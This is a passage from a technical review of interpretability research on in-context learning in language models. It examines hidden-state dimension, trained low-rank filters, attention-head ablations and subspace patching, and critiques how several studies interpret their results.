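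*The Geometry of Prompting* also reports that, with five demonstrations, accuracy ranged from below 10% to about 60% across random samples of demonstrations, while the separability of the classes barely changed. Such a wide range suggests that all the test sentences in a run shared the same demonstrations, because drawing new ones for each sentence would have averaged out their effects. If so, differences between demonstrations did not inflate the within-class dimension in these experiments.

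### Labels defined by the model's own directions

In the most informative experiment, Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026, *Large language models reorganize representational geometry during in-context learning*) used the model's hidden states to define the labels, which let them vary how hard the task was to learn while keeping the kind of text the same. They averaged the hidden states at a chosen layer over each sentence's tokens and found the principal directions of these averages. They labeled a sentence 1 if its average lay on the positive side of a given direction and 0 otherwise.

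The principal directions ranged from the first, which has the highest variance, to the 512th. Another task used the direction that best predicts the dataset's original labels, such as whether an action is morally acceptable. Most principal directions match these labels poorly, so the model has to infer the rule from the demonstrations.

Each prompt was a sequence of 500 labeled sentences. Xiong and colleagues read the model's prediction just before each label, so one prompt gave results for every number of demonstrations from 0 to 499. They tested eight instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, on moral judgements from the ETHICS dataset. They defined tasks at five layers of each model and ran 200 prompts per task, using each of 100 random sequences once with its original labels and once with the labels swapped.

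Accuracy improved substantially when the labels followed the first, second, fourth or eighth direction, or the one that predicts the original labels. In these tasks, the within-class dimension at the final layer fell as examples accumulated. When the labels followed the 32nd, 128th or 512th direction, accuracy was much lower, and the dimension changed little or rose slightly.

The sentences come from the same dataset and the prompts are equally long, so neither the text nor the number of examples can explain the difference between tasks. The fall in dimension must depend on the labels, and it occurs when the model learns to predict them.

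This result still doesn't show that the model removed anything. Instead of the participation ratio, Xiong and colleagues used a measure that depends on the points in each class that would most constrain a boundary between two classes. It also divides each class's states by the distance of the class mean from the overall mean. Moving the classes apart could therefore change the measured dimension even if the variation within each class stayed the same.

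Accuracy and dimension had a correlation of −0.87 across all combinations of model, task, layer and number of examples, and −0.58 for one model, Qwen3 4B, across five datasets. The first figure in particular is weaker evidence than it looks that either affects the other, because both differ between easy and hard tasks and change as examples accumulate, so they would be correlated anyway.

Xiong and colleagues then compared the models' answers with those of six simple learning rules applied to the same final-layer states. A prototype learner, which averages the examples of each class and assigns a new sentence to the class with the nearer average, matched the models best. The other rules included one that stores every example and several that continually adjust their estimates. Some of the rules that adjust a linear boundary predicted the labels more accurately than the language models did,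 so the states contained information that the models didn't use.

A prototype learner would have trouble with low-variance directions. Suppose the sentence states are normally distributed and the labels follow direction k. Averaging n examples gives an estimated difference between the class means, and the learner scores a new state by its dot product with that difference. Direction k contributes a variance of about 2.5λₖ² to the score, while errors in the averages contribute about 4Σλᵢ²/n. The two are equal, giving roughly 75% accuracy, when

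n ≈ 1.6 / (p² × PR)

where p is direction k's share of the variance and PR is the participation ratio. With a ratio of 50, the learner needs about 3 examples for a direction with 10% of the variance, 310 for one with 1% and 31,000 for one with 0.1%. This is an idealised calculation, but it suggests why 500 examples are enough for some directions and far too few for others.

### Variation caused by the demonstrations

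Demonstrations can change the measured dimension simply because they differ between prompts. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *From Compression to Expansion*, measured the resulting variation in last-token states on tasks such as converting a letter to uppercase or giving the next letter of the alphabet. Every prompt had the same query, so all the variation within a task came from the demonstrations. At the layer where states from the same task were most similar relative to the distance between tasks, this variance fell roughly in proportion to 1/K, where K is the number of demonstrations.

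This is the rate expected if the model averaged K independent samples, and Jiang and colleagues prove it for a simplified one-layer attention model. When they lengthened the prompt by repeating existing demonstrations, accuracy and their measure of compactness stayed about the same, so what matters is new examples rather than prompt length.

Their compactness measure is the variance within a task divided by the squared distance between task means. It fell at every layer as they added demonstrations. It doesn't measure dimension, since shrinking the spread equally in all directions would lower it but leave the dimension unchanged.

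The effect on dimension can be calculated in an invented example. Suppose the queries vary with unit variance in 10 directions, each demonstration adds unit variance in 100 other directions, and the final state contains the average contribution of the demonstrations.

| Demonstrations | Added variance per direction | Ratio with different demonstrations in each prompt | Ratio with the same demonstrations in every prompt |
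|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 110 | 10 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 64 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 36 | 10 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 22 | 10 |

When each prompt has different demonstrations, the ratio rises and then falls, even though the part of the state that describes the query never changes. Neither change is therefore evidence that the model has enriched or filtered its representation of the query.

This could explain much of the pattern that Janapati and Ji found. It could explain why dimension was higher with demonstrations than after fine-tuning, because their fine-tuned models received prompts without demonstrations. It would also explain why the dimension with demonstrations stayed high in the last layers. Their control, in which no two prompts shared a demonstration, would preserve this effect.

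The example doesn't reproduce their results exactly, because its peak comes at one demonstration instead of 5 to 10. A real model may make little use of the first demonstration and rely more on demonstrations once several agree. TwoNN would probably fall more slowly than the participation ratio, since small random differences strongly affect the distances between near neighbours. This slow decline could look like a plateau.

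### Comparing the studies

| Source | Measure | Layers | States | Demonstrations | Change as demonstrations increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Participation ratio | Across the network | Pairs of classes pooled | 0–24 | Falls from 4 to 24 |
| Janapati and Ji | TwoNN | Average over all layers | All classes pooled | 0–20 | Rises until about 5–10, then levels off or falls |
| Doimo and colleagues | GRIDE | Middle | All classes pooled | 0–5 | Peak rises from 14 to 16.5 |
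| Doimo and colleagues | GRIDE | Final | All classes pooled | 0–5 | Declines towards the output with demonstrations, rises without them |
| *The Geometry of Prompting* | Participation ratio | Across the network | Within each class | 1–40 | Falls |
| Xiong and colleagues | Dimension of boundary-constraining points | Final | Within each class | 0–499 | Falls for high-variance directions, otherwise changes little or rises |
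| Jiang and colleagues | Variance relative to distance between tasks (not a dimension) | Across the network | Within each task | Several values, 15 by default | Falls |

Some of the apparent disagreement arises because the studies tested different numbers of demonstrations. Doimo and colleagues stopped at five, around where Janapati and Ji's curves begin to level off, so the two studies are compatible on the initial rise. Yang and colleagues compared results from 4 to 24 demonstrations, which is mostly the range where Janapati and Ji also found a plateau or a fall.

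Pooling probably matters too. As in the two-class example, moving the classes apart could greatly lower Yang and colleagues' pooled ratio while barely changing the TwoNN estimate.

These explanations are inferences from comparing studies that differed in several ways at once. A direct test would use the same queries under two conditions, one with the same demonstrations in every prompt and the other with a new sample for each query. Repeating the first condition with many sets of demonstrations would show how much the result depends on the particular set. If the early rise disappeared in the first condition, sampling different demonstrations would be its main cause, but if it remained, the demonstrations would be changing how the model represents the queries.

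## The claim that demonstrations remove irrelevant information

Changes in dimension can't show whether demonstrations add content to a hidden state or remove it, because either can raise or lower the dimension. Cho, Yang and colleagues tested removal more directly in a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. They trained a small filter that makes a model answer zero-shot prompts correctly, and measured whether demonstrations move hidden states towards the directions the filter uses. They then disabled the attention heads that seemed to cause the movement. The results are good evidence that a few directions carry enough information for simple classification, and that these heads contribute to accuracy. They are weaker evidence of removal, because the filter can also add label words to the state, and the heads may work by adding information about the query.

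### The hypothesis

According to the hypothesis, a zero-shot state contains information for many possible tasks. Given the prompt "Donald Trump, label:", the model's top answer was "President", and the other candidates included "Republican", "American", "Human" and "Male". The information for any one task lies in a small task subspace, and everything outside it interferes with the answer. Demonstrations lead the model to remove the interfering part.

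The task subspace is supposed to determine the wording of the answer as well as its meaning, for example whether a good review gets the label "positive" or "+". Cho and colleagues therefore call it the task-verbalization subspace.

### The trained filter

The filter replaces the last token's hidden state h after a chosen layer with

(hE + b)D

Here h is a row of d numbers. The encoder E is a d-by-r matrix that reduces h to r numbers, b is a list of r constants, and the decoder D is an r-by-d matrix that turns the r numbers back into a state of d numbers. With r = 2 in Llama 3.2-1B, the later layers receive all their information about the prompt through two numbers instead of 2,048.

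Cho and colleagues froze the model's own weights and trained only E, b and D. They trained on 2,048 zero-shot prompts with their correct labels, going through the set four times and updating the filter after every 32 prompts, for a total of 256 updates. They tested the filter on 512 other prompts, with the same exact-match scoring as the zero-shot baseline.

They also blocked the last token from attending to earlier tokens in every layer after the filter. Without this block, later attention heads could retrieve information from the review that the filter had discarded, so a correct answer wouldn't show that the filtered state was sufficient.

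The block means that the filter can only use information from the review that has already reached the last token. In the earliest layers, the state at the final colon is nearly the same for every prompt, so no filter there could separate good reviews from bad ones. As expected, accuracy began to rise at about the layers where the last token's state starts to encode the review well.

On SST-2, a rank-2 filter was enough to raise Llama 3.2-1B's accuracy far above its zero-shot level of 4.5%. This is less surprising given the earlier finding that zero-shot states are already separable. If a linear boundary can divide the two classes, a single number per review is enough to determine which side the review is on.

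### Reading the class and writing the label

Cho and colleagues then tested what each half of the filter does. They took a filter trained to produce "positive" and "negative" and retrained it to produce "A" and "B", freezing one half in some runs.

| Part retrained | Accuracy with the labels "A" and "B" |
|---|---|
| Encoder and decoder | 0.88 |
| Encoder only | 0.00 |
| Decoder only | 0.84 |

Retraining the encoder alone failed completely. Without retraining, the decoder can only produce states within a small subspace, and apparently none of them leads to "A" or "B". Retraining the decoder alone worked almost as well as retraining both. The encoder must therefore extract the sentiment of the review in a form that doesn't depend on the label words, which the decoder supplies.

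This is a problem for the view that the filter only removes information. Nothing in a zero-shot prompt links good reviews to the letter "A", so the decoder must have added that link. At least in this experiment, the trained filter adds information as well as removing it. The same may be true of the original filter, because the zero-shot model mostly didn't answer "positive" or "negative" either.

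### The classifier objection

A filter trained on correct labels could be a classifier. Suppose one coordinate of the state is +1 for good reviews and −1 for bad ones, but the later layers don't use it. A projector that keeps only this coordinate wouldn't help the model answer, but a trained filter of width 1 could multiply the coordinate by the label direction, and the model would answer correctly. The filter's success would show that the state contains the sentiment, but not that irrelevant information had been hiding it.

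Several of Cho and colleagues' results bear on this objection, though they don't discuss it by name. They show that the filter discards a lot. A projection of rank r can keep at most the variance along the top r principal directions, so it loses at least the variance outside them. They also found that the encoder's directions lie mostly outside the space of the top 64 principal directions, so the actual loss is probably well above this minimum. But a large loss doesn't distinguish the filter from a classifier, which also discards nearly everything except the class.

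Another weakness of the comparison with the top 64 directions is that the figures would also be low if much of the encoder stayed close to its random starting values during its 256 updates. A random direction in 2,048 dimensions has only about 18% of its length inside a given 64-dimensional subspace.

The transfer to "A" and "B" doesn't answer the objection either, since a classifier's internal score would transfer equally well. The best reply is that hidden states from ordinary few-shot prompts, which weren't used to train the filter, also move towards the task subspace as demonstrations accumulate. This suggests that the subspace is related to how the model normally works, but it doesn't show that the movement consists of removing irrelevant information.

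The objection does not apply to the rank-10 truncation by Yang and colleagues, which uses no labels. But they applied it to few-shot states, and the mean state may account for part of the gain.

A cleaner version of the filter experiment would use a true projector, UUᵀ, with no added constants. This filter could remove components of the state but couldn't rotate them towards the label words. If it raised zero-shot accuracy nearly as much as the unrestricted filter, the case for removal would be much stronger.

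### Eccentricity and covariance flux

Cho and colleagues used two measures to look for removal of irrelevant information in ordinary few-shot prompts, with no filter in place. One is eccentricity, the first principal direction's share of the variance (p₁ in the discussion of effective dimension). They used it to measure how much the model has removed, reasoning that a purer state varies mostly along one direction.

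Covariance flux uses the filter from the zero-shot experiment to measure whether the right information remains. They passed the few-shot states through the filter of width 8 for the same layer and calculated

flux = total variance of the filtered states / total variance of the original states

The constants b don't affect the variance. If the filter were a projector, the flux would be exactly the share of variance within the task subspace. But the trained filter can also stretch the states, and one that doubled their length would quadruple the flux. Comparing the flux for different prompts at the same layer is still valid because the filter is the same, but comparing it across layers is much less meaningful.

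They gave each of 512 SST-2 queries two random samples of demonstrations, which yielded 1,024 states per condition, and varied the number of demonstrations from 0 to 256. In the later layers of Llama 3.2-1B, eccentricity rose to a maximum of about 60%, which corresponds to an effective dimension between 1.7 and 2.8 by the bounds given earlier. The flux in the later layers also rose and levelled off at about the same number of demonstrations as accuracy.

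On SST-2, eccentricity fell over the first few demonstrations and then rose. Cho and colleagues explain this by looking at which principal direction separates the classes at layer 13. With no demonstrations, the third direction separated them, so the highest-variance direction had little to do with sentiment. If the first demonstrations reduce the variance along that highest-variance direction, eccentricity falls. By four demonstrations, the first principal direction separated the classes and eccentricity reached its minimum. On MR, another dataset of film reviews, the first direction separated the classes from the start, and eccentricity rose without an initial fall.

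This explanation fits both datasets, but both measures are ratios, so they could behave the same way if the model enlarged the relevant directions instead of shrinking the others. The match between flux and accuracy is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the filter's training selected directions that distinguish the classes. Anything that moves the classes apart along those directions will tend to raise both flux and accuracy.

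### Random and absent labels

Changing the labels in the demonstrations affects eccentricity and accuracy differently. The researchers tried two changes on MR with eight demonstrations. In one, they chose each label at random. In the other, they used only demonstrations whose label differed from the query's correct label.

| Demonstrations | Eccentricity | Accuracy on MR | Average accuracy on six datasets |
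|---|---|---|---|
| None | Lower than with eight normal demonstrations | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Eight, normal labels | High | 90.2% | 71.0% |
| Eight, random labels | Lower than with normal labels | 88.8% | 64.3% |
| Eight, correct label absent | Higher than with normal labels | 44.9% | 14.5% |

Cho and colleagues interpret the lower eccentricity with random labels as a sign that the demonstrations remove less irrelevant information, because mismatched labels make them less effective. They suggest that leaving a label out of the prompt narrows the task, so the model treats more information as redundant. In support, they note that the effect is weaker in datasets with more than two labels, where leaving one out narrows the task less.

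A simpler explanation is that the prompts differ between the classes. In the absent-label condition of a two-label dataset, each query follows eight demonstrations with the opposite label. The demonstrations' label is then a large source of variation between the states, and it could easily dominate the first principal direction even if the demonstrations removed no information. In a dataset with more labels, the demonstrations for different classes are more alike, which would also explain the weaker effect there. Calculating eccentricity separately for positive and negative queries would eliminate this source of variation.

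### Finding the denoising heads

Neither measure shows whether the geometric change causes the gain in accuracy or only accompanies it. To test this, Cho and colleagues looked for the attention heads that produce the change. They took prompts with eight demonstrations, set the output of one head to zero and recalculated the flux at the end of that head's layer. If the flux fell by more than a threshold of 3.5% or 5%, they classed the head as a denoising head. They relied on flux because removing irrelevant variation can raise or lower eccentricity.

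Denoising heads occurred in almost every layer of Llama 3.2-1B, as did heads with the opposite effect, whose removal raised the flux. The denoising heads outnumbered their opposites only in the middle and later layers, where the flux also rises with demonstrations. The method may miss some heads because it ignores any effect that appears only in later layers.

The researchers also scored every head by how much the last token attends to the labels in the demonstrations, as Yang and colleagues did to find induction heads. The high-scoring heads were in similar layers to the denoising heads but were rarely the same heads. This is reasonable evidence that the flux depends partly on something other than copying labels.

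One of the denoising heads, in layer 9, attends almost entirely to the query and, as many heads do by default, to the start of the prompt. On SST-2, its attention concentrates on words that express sentiment. Demonstrations can still influence such a head indirectly, because earlier layers have brought information from them into the last token's state, which the head uses to select which words of the query to attend to.

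This description sounds more like amplification than removal. The head attends to the sentiment words and adds their content to the last token's state again, and nothing in the attention pattern shows it subtracting anything. Cho and colleagues similarly describe the head as "amplifying task-related representations, so as to relatively reduce task-irrelevant information".

The set of denoising heads also varies a lot between datasets. An earlier version of the paper compares sets of 47 heads, one for each of the six datasets, and any two sets share between 6 and 18 heads. Llama 3.2-1B has 512 heads, so two random sets of 47 would share about 4 on average, and the overlap is therefore above chance. But SST-2 and MR share only 12 heads, even though both involve labelling film reviews as positive or negative. MR shares more (18) with AGNews, which is about news topics. Cho and colleagues take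 the variation as a sign that most denoising heads are specialised for particular datasets, but some of it could be noise in the selection.

Researchers choose some tasks, find the attention heads that matter for them and name those heads after the tasks or the observed behaviour. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) criticises this general approach as "largely heuristic". The name "denoising head" is likewise not fully supported by its test, which shows only that the flux falls without the head.

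### Removing the denoising heads

The researchers then set the outputs of all the denoising heads to zero at once. For comparison, they removed the same number of random heads from each layer. The table gives average accuracy over the six datasets with eight demonstrations, except that the Llama 3-13B-Instruct results are for SST-2 only.

| Model | Labels in the demonstrations | Intact | Without denoising heads | Without random heads |
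|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-1B | Randomly sampled examples | 71.02% | 55.04% | 67.29% |
| Llama 3.2-1B | Correct label absent | 14.54% | 1.06% | 10.65% |
| Llama 3-8B | Randomly sampled examples | 77.63% | 72.05% | 76.38% |
| Llama 3-8B | Correct label absent | 21.66% | 7.52% | 18.94% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Randomly sampled examples | 73.97% | 68.41% | 74.31% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Correct label absent | 23.49% | 11.59% | 26.82% |
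| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Randomly sampled examples | 77.24% | 75.57% | 77.28% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Correct label absent | 48.70% | 37.51% | 46.32% |
| Llama 3-13B-Instruct | Randomly sampled examples | 76.86% | 71.58% | 77.83% |
| Llama 3-13B-Instruct | Correct label absent | 29.59% | 10.35% | 32.13% |

With randomly sampled demonstrations, removing the denoising heads lowered accuracy by 16 points in Llama 3.2-1B and by about 5 or 6 points in three of the other models. Accuracy fell much further, almost to zero, when Yang and colleagues removed the heads that attend to the labels. Cho and colleagues accept that induction heads contribute more. But they searched every layer only in Llama 3.2-1B, so the other models probably have more denoising heads that remained active.

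The result for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct is weak. Removing its denoising heads lowered accuracy by only 1.7 points, and the researchers estimate that removing random heads would lower it at least as much 18% of the time. The drop was larger when the correct label was absent, but the model still answered 37.5% of queries correctly. The search covered half of the model's layers, as it did in the base version of Qwen2.5-3B, which showed a clearer drop. The instruct model may rely less on demonstrations, because its zero-shot accuracy averaged about 24%, compared with 13% for the base version. On Subjective (the SUBJ dataset described earlier), removing the denoising heads doubled its accuracy in the absent-label condition, from 15% to 30%.

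The absent-label condition matters most for the hypothesis, because an induction head can't copy a label that isn't there. In this condition, removing denoising heads lowered Llama 3.2-1B's average accuracy from 14.54% to 1.06%, but more than four fifths of that drop came from MR (44.9% to 1.3%) and AGNews (23.8% to zero). Results on these two datasets also varied widely between different sets of random heads. On Subjective and FP, a dataset of financial news, the intact model was already at or close to zero, so removing heads could hardly make a difference. The average drop is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that denoising heads account for nearly all the remaining accuracy.

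In the absent-label condition on a two-label dataset, every demonstration has the wrong label for the query, so a model that only copies labels from the demonstrations will get every answer wrong. The denoising heads that attend to the query's sentiment words may lead the model to choose the other label. Without them, it would follow the demonstrations, and its accuracy would be near zero. The heads would therefore be essential in this condition even if they only added information about the query.

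Cho and colleagues overstate their case when they conclude that induction heads and denoising heads together explain almost all of in-context learning. A mechanism with several necessary parts can fail when any one of them is missing, and they found another such part themselves. Removing a single head in layer 6 of Llama 3.2-1B greatly reduced accuracy, and by their account this head is neither a typical induction head nor a denoising head. At the final colon, it attends to the colon before each demonstration's label, where the model has already computed a prediction for that demonstration. They suggest that the head copies these states forward and combines them into an updated task vector. If so, it writes content from the demonstrations into the query's state.

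### Written instructions

A prompt can also state the task in an instruction, such as "Please predict the sentiment of the following sentence". Cho and colleagues tested instructions with and without a list of the permitted labels. On MR, Llama 3.2-1B's accuracy rose from 0.0% with no instruction to 42.2% with the basic instruction and 46.7% with the label list, but eccentricity and flux barely changed. They conclude that only demonstrations cause the removal of irrelevant information and that instructions work by a different mechanism.

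But an instruction could help by shifting every query's state equally towards the label words. Neither measure would detect this, because both depend only on variance. Such a shift could account for the improvement on MR, because always answering "positive" would score about 50% on a balanced two-label dataset. It could raise accuracy further in a model whose zero-shot states already separate the classes in the right direction. In Qwen2.5-3B, the instruction with the label list reached 84.4% on MR, compared with 91.3% for eight demonstrations.

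Instructions didn't always improve accuracy. On the Subjective dataset, accuracy stayed at zero in all six models, with or without the label list. Llama 3-13B-Instruct averaged 6.3% with the basic instruction, down from 27.2% with none. Still, the improvement on other datasets shows that a model can become much more accurate without the geometric change that supposedly indicates that irrelevant information has been removed.

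Cho and colleagues cite *The Geometry of Prompting* in support of their result, but it found that instructions change the last-token states. Compared with the bare sentence, an instruction listing five emotions made the states of different classes more separable from about layer 8 onwards, largely by lowering the participation ratio within each class. The states that barely changed with instructions were averages over the sentence's own tokens. An instruction placed after the sentence cannot affect those tokens, but here the instruction came first, so the model could have used it while processing the sentence.

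The two papers measured different things in different models, so they don't strictly contradict each other. Cho and colleagues pooled the classes, while *The Geometry of Prompting* measured the spread within each class. Together, they suggest that instructions and demonstrations differ in degree, since demonstrations increased separability further. Even so, the model was less accurate with only a few demonstrations than with an instruction. *The Geometry of Prompting* attributes this to poorer alignment with the label words.

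### Country to capital and person to profession

The filter failed on a task that asks for the capital of a country. At every layer and width, up to 8,192, the loss (which is higher when the model gives the right answer less probability) was no lower than in the ordinary zero-shot run. On a similar task that asks for a person's profession, a low-rank filter did better than the zero-shot run. Eccentricity also rose clearly with demonstrations for professions but not for capitals.

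Cho and colleagues attribute the difference to the structure of the tasks. Many people share a profession, so the answer "nurse" leaves out most of the information about who the person is, but each country has its own capital, so "Tokyo" still identifies Japan. They argue that demonstrations therefore can't remove irrelevant information in a one-to-one task.

This argument is mistaken because a hidden state can contain more than the information needed to identify the country. A state for Japan could have separate components for its capital, language and currency. Removing the language and currency components would make "Tokyo" easier to read out, even though anyone who knows geography could still work out the country from the capital. Similarly, a full name and birthplace together identify nearly everyone, but removing a person's profession from the hidden state could still help a model asked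 for their name and birthplace.

The width of the filters is even stronger evidence against the explanation. A filter with a width of 2,048 or more can pass on the entire state of Llama 3.2-1B unchanged. If the filters failed because a one-to-one task requires keeping all the information, the wide ones should have worked. They also failed, so the cause is probably how the researchers inserted or trained the filter.

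English-to-Chinese translation also doesn't fit. Cho and colleagues point out that translation isn't one-to-one, because different sentences can have the same translation. Eccentricity changed with demonstrations in the pattern they associate with removal, but they couldn't find a good linear filter for this task either. They suggest that the possible outputs lie on a curved surface, which a linear filter can't isolate.

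Blocking attention in the later layers is one likely cause of the failure on capitals, because a model may find the capital by attending to the country's name in those layers. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) provide evidence for this in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*. They replaced the last token's state in a zero-shot prompt with the last token's state from a prompt that had demonstrations and a different query. In three models, accuracy on capitals rose from 0.00–0.21 to 0.58–0.76, close to the 0.76–0.82 achieved with ordinary demonstrations. The inserted state came from a prompt with a different query, so the model must have obtained the country from its name in the later layers.

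The capital may also be easier to extract from the state at the country's name than from the state at the final colon. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023) describes a relation such as "is the capital of" as a linear map plus a constant, applied to the subject's state. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) trained such maps, with rank 512, to take the subject's state to the unembedding vector of the right answer. The study scored each map by the average of 1 divided by the right answer's rank, so a map that always ranked it second would score 0.5. The averages at the best layer ranged from 0.44 for facts about films to 0.69 for facts about people. Not all of these facts are one-to-one, but a low-rank map can recover many specific facts from the subject's position.

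The training data could also explain the difference between the two tasks. If the researchers kept the test countries out of training, the filter never saw the correct capitals, whereas most of the professions in the test would have appeared in training. A filter could then get a lower loss than the zero-shot run by always giving high probabilities to common professions, without using the person's name. This couldn't work for capitals, so the contrast between the tasks is what we would expect if the classifier objection is right.

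Cho and colleagues cite *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025), in which Dong, Jiang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about one-to-one tasks. Dong, Jiang and colleagues argue that inserting a task vector gives the model only a rank-one linear map, which can't solve a class of "bijection tasks" they constructed. In one based on uppercase letters, task vectors produced the right letter but not reliably the right case. This limit doesn't apply to all one-to-one tasks, since Hendel and colleagues' inserted states reached 0.98 on ordinary uppercasing, where each lowercase letter also has exactly one answer.

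Removal may still play little part in recalling capitals, even though the one-to-one argument for that conclusion fails. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, replaced some feed-forward outputs in GPT2-Medium with a vector from another prompt, which changed the model's answer from a country to its capital. This worked even in prompts with no sign of the original task, although it had no real effect for 20% of capitals in those prompts and 37% in prompts of the original kind. Adding a vector can therefore be enough to change the answer from a country to its capital. To find out why the filter failed, one could place it at the country's name, or leave it at the final colon and allow later attention to the rest of the prompt.

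## Testing small subspaces by keeping, removing and patching them

A projector is a stricter test than the trained filter in the previous section, because the filter could also add label words to a hidden state. Researchers use projectors to keep a small subspace of the hidden state, remove it, or copy it from one run of a model into another. In two recent studies, subspaces of 1 to 73 dimensions out of about 4,000 were enough to preserve or restore most of a model's accuracy. These results are weaker evidence than they look about how a model does a task, because a subspace found near the output may contain only the answer, and a subspace can pass all three tests by using a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

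### The three interventions

Let P = UUᵀ be the projector onto the subspace, μ a fixed reference state, and h′ the state at the same layer and token in a different run. The interventions replace the state h with one of the following:

keep: μ + P(h − μ)

remove: μ + (I − P)(h − μ)

patch: h + P(h′ − h)

Keeping tests whether the subspace is sufficient. If the model still does the task, the later layers need nothing from h except its components in the subspace. An average over unrelated text is a safer choice of μ than an average over prompts for the same task, because the same-task average could itself favour the label words, as in the rank-10 truncation by Yang and colleagues.

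Removing the subspace tests whether it is necessary. If accuracy falls on the task being studied but not on other tasks, this shows that the model depended on the subspace at that layer. If accuracy doesn't fall, the model may still normally use the subspace but have a second copy of the information elsewhere.

In a typical patching experiment, h comes from a corrupted prompt that the model answers badly, and h′ comes from a clean version. If the patch restores the right answer, the subspace is sufficient to carry the difference between the two runs. This is weaker than sufficiency in the keep test, because patching leaves in place everything outside the subspace that the runs have in common. Patching the complement, with I − P in place of P, tests whether the rest of the state can carry the difference too.

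### A regression model with few relevant directions

*In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) begins with a mathematical model of in-context learning. Each input x has d coordinates, and its label is y = w·x, where the weights w define the task. The tasks differ in only r directions, so w = Uβ, where U is a d-by-r matrix and β contains r numbers. The label is then β·z, where z = Uᵀx. The remaining d − r coordinates of x, called t here, do not affect the label.

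A learner that isn't given U can still give weight to irrelevant coordinates. Suppose the true rule is y = 3x₁ and the only demonstration is x = (1, 1) with y = 3. A learner restricted to x₁ recovers the rule. Ridge regression, which fits all the weights while penalising large ones, gives each coordinate a weight of about 1.5.

Using ridge regression as a stand-in for in-context learning, Tang and colleagues split its prediction exactly into the prediction it would make from z alone and a leakage term from the other coordinates. They assume noiseless labels, and relevant coordinates that are uncorrelated with irrelevant ones. With M demonstrations, the following bound then holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

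error ≤ K₁|z|√L/M + K₂(|t| + R|z|/√M) · R√(L/M), where L = r + log(a/δ)

K₁, K₂ and a are constants, and R measures the total spread of the irrelevant coordinates. The first term depends on r but not on d, so if it were the only term, a task with few relevant directions would be easy to learn however many dimensions the vectors had.

The second term is often much larger. If every coordinate has unit variance, |t| and R are both about √(d − r), and the term is at least about K₂(d − r)√(r/M). For d = 4,096, r = 73 and 1,000 demonstrations, this is about 1,100 × K₂, while a typical label is only 8.5 in size. The bound is therefore informative only when the irrelevant variation is small, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge this dependence.

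The proof also requires at least r demonstrations, but the experiment below uses 12 and a subspace of about 70 dimensions, so the theorem motivates the experiment but doesn't predict its results. Twelve may be enough for a language model because it has already learned relations such as country to capital and only has to identify which one the demonstrations share.

### Patching 73 dimensions in Llama-3-8B

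The experiment used 34 relations from CounterFact, a dataset of facts. A clean prompt had 12 demonstrations of one relation. A corrupted prompt had the same format and length, but changes such as shuffled labels hid the relation. Tang and colleagues first patched the last token's whole state from the clean run into the corrupted one. Patching had almost no effect in layers 0–14 and worked well only after layer 21, so they chose layer 30 of the 32-layer network.

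They then collected the states at that layer as the rows of a matrix H. Each row of a second matrix, Y, held the target for one prompt, which was the unembedding vector of the correct answer's first token. The left singular vectors of HᵀY/n are the directions in which the states covary most strongly with the targets. Tang and colleagues kept enough of these directions to account for 98% of the squared singular values. This took 68 to 73 directions, except in Qwen2.5-7B at layer 27, where it took 45.

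| Intervention on the last token's state | Llama-3-8B accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None, corrupted prompt | 40.0% | 32.5% |
| None, clean prompt | 66.0% | 57.0% |
| Whole state patched | 65.5% | 57.0% |
| Subspace patched | 60.5% | 53.0% |
| Complement patched | 40.0% | 21.0% |

In Llama-3-8B, patching 73 of 4,096 dimensions recovered 78.8% of the gap between corrupted and clean prompts, and patching the other 4,023 recovered nothing. (The paper also calls the 40.0% baseline zero-shot, so it isn't clear whether those prompts had shuffled demonstrations or none.)

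A second experiment suggests that the complement has more effect than it first appeared to. Tang and colleagues took the change that demonstrations make to a zero-shot state, h₁ − h₀, and added only the part in the subspace or only the part in the complement to the zero-shot state. The subspace part gave an accuracy of 51% with one demonstration and about 66% with 4 or more. The complement part gave 39% with one demonstration, rising to 58% with more. The full model's accuracy rose from 55% to 75%. The complement therefore also contains much of what the later demonstrations contribute.

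The researchers also ran the model on the same entity with demonstrations of two different relations, and copied the part of the hidden state in the subspace from one run into the other. The model's answer followed the inserted relation 58.8% of the time, compared with 2.5% without intervention. Using a random subspace of the same rank gave 2.3%, and using one fitted to an unrelated task gave 3.3%.

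The random subspace is a weak control because it matches the number of directions but not the size of the change. On average, 73 random directions contain only 1.8% of a vector's squared length. A better control would use other directions along which the two states differ just as much.

Another test added noise of equal length inside and outside the subspace. Noise about twice as long as the state cut accuracy to the low 20s when added inside the subspace, but left about two thirds when added outside it. However, noise confined to 73 dimensions is about 7.4 times as strong along each direction as noise spread over 4,023, so this comparison also favours the subspace.

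### The task or only the answer

By layer 30, the clean run has probably computed the answer. If the query asks for the capital of Japan, patching could copy "Tokyo" into the corrupted run, and the last layers would output it without any information about the task. The task swap has the same problem, since the inserted state comes from a run that has already answered the other question about the same entity. The method for finding the subspace makes such copying more likely, because it selects directions that vary with the answer's unembedding vector.

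The number of dimensions also suggests that the subspace contains more than the task. If it held only which relation the task uses, each relation would be a single point, and 34 points span at most 33 dimensions, less than half the estimated 68 to 73. Sampling noise explains little of the difference, because the estimate levelled off at 61–62 when Tang and colleagues used more data. Most of the extra dimensions probably distinguish between answers within a relation.

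The researchers' main evidence for a task representation is that states cluster by relation within the subspace. On a scale where 1 means perfectly separated clusters, clustering by relation scored 0.41 in the subspace and 0.11 in the full state. States in the subspace did not cluster by prompt format (−0.01). A subspace that represented answers would show the same pattern, because the answers to one relation tend to be similar words, such as names of cities, and changing the prompt format doesn't change the answer.

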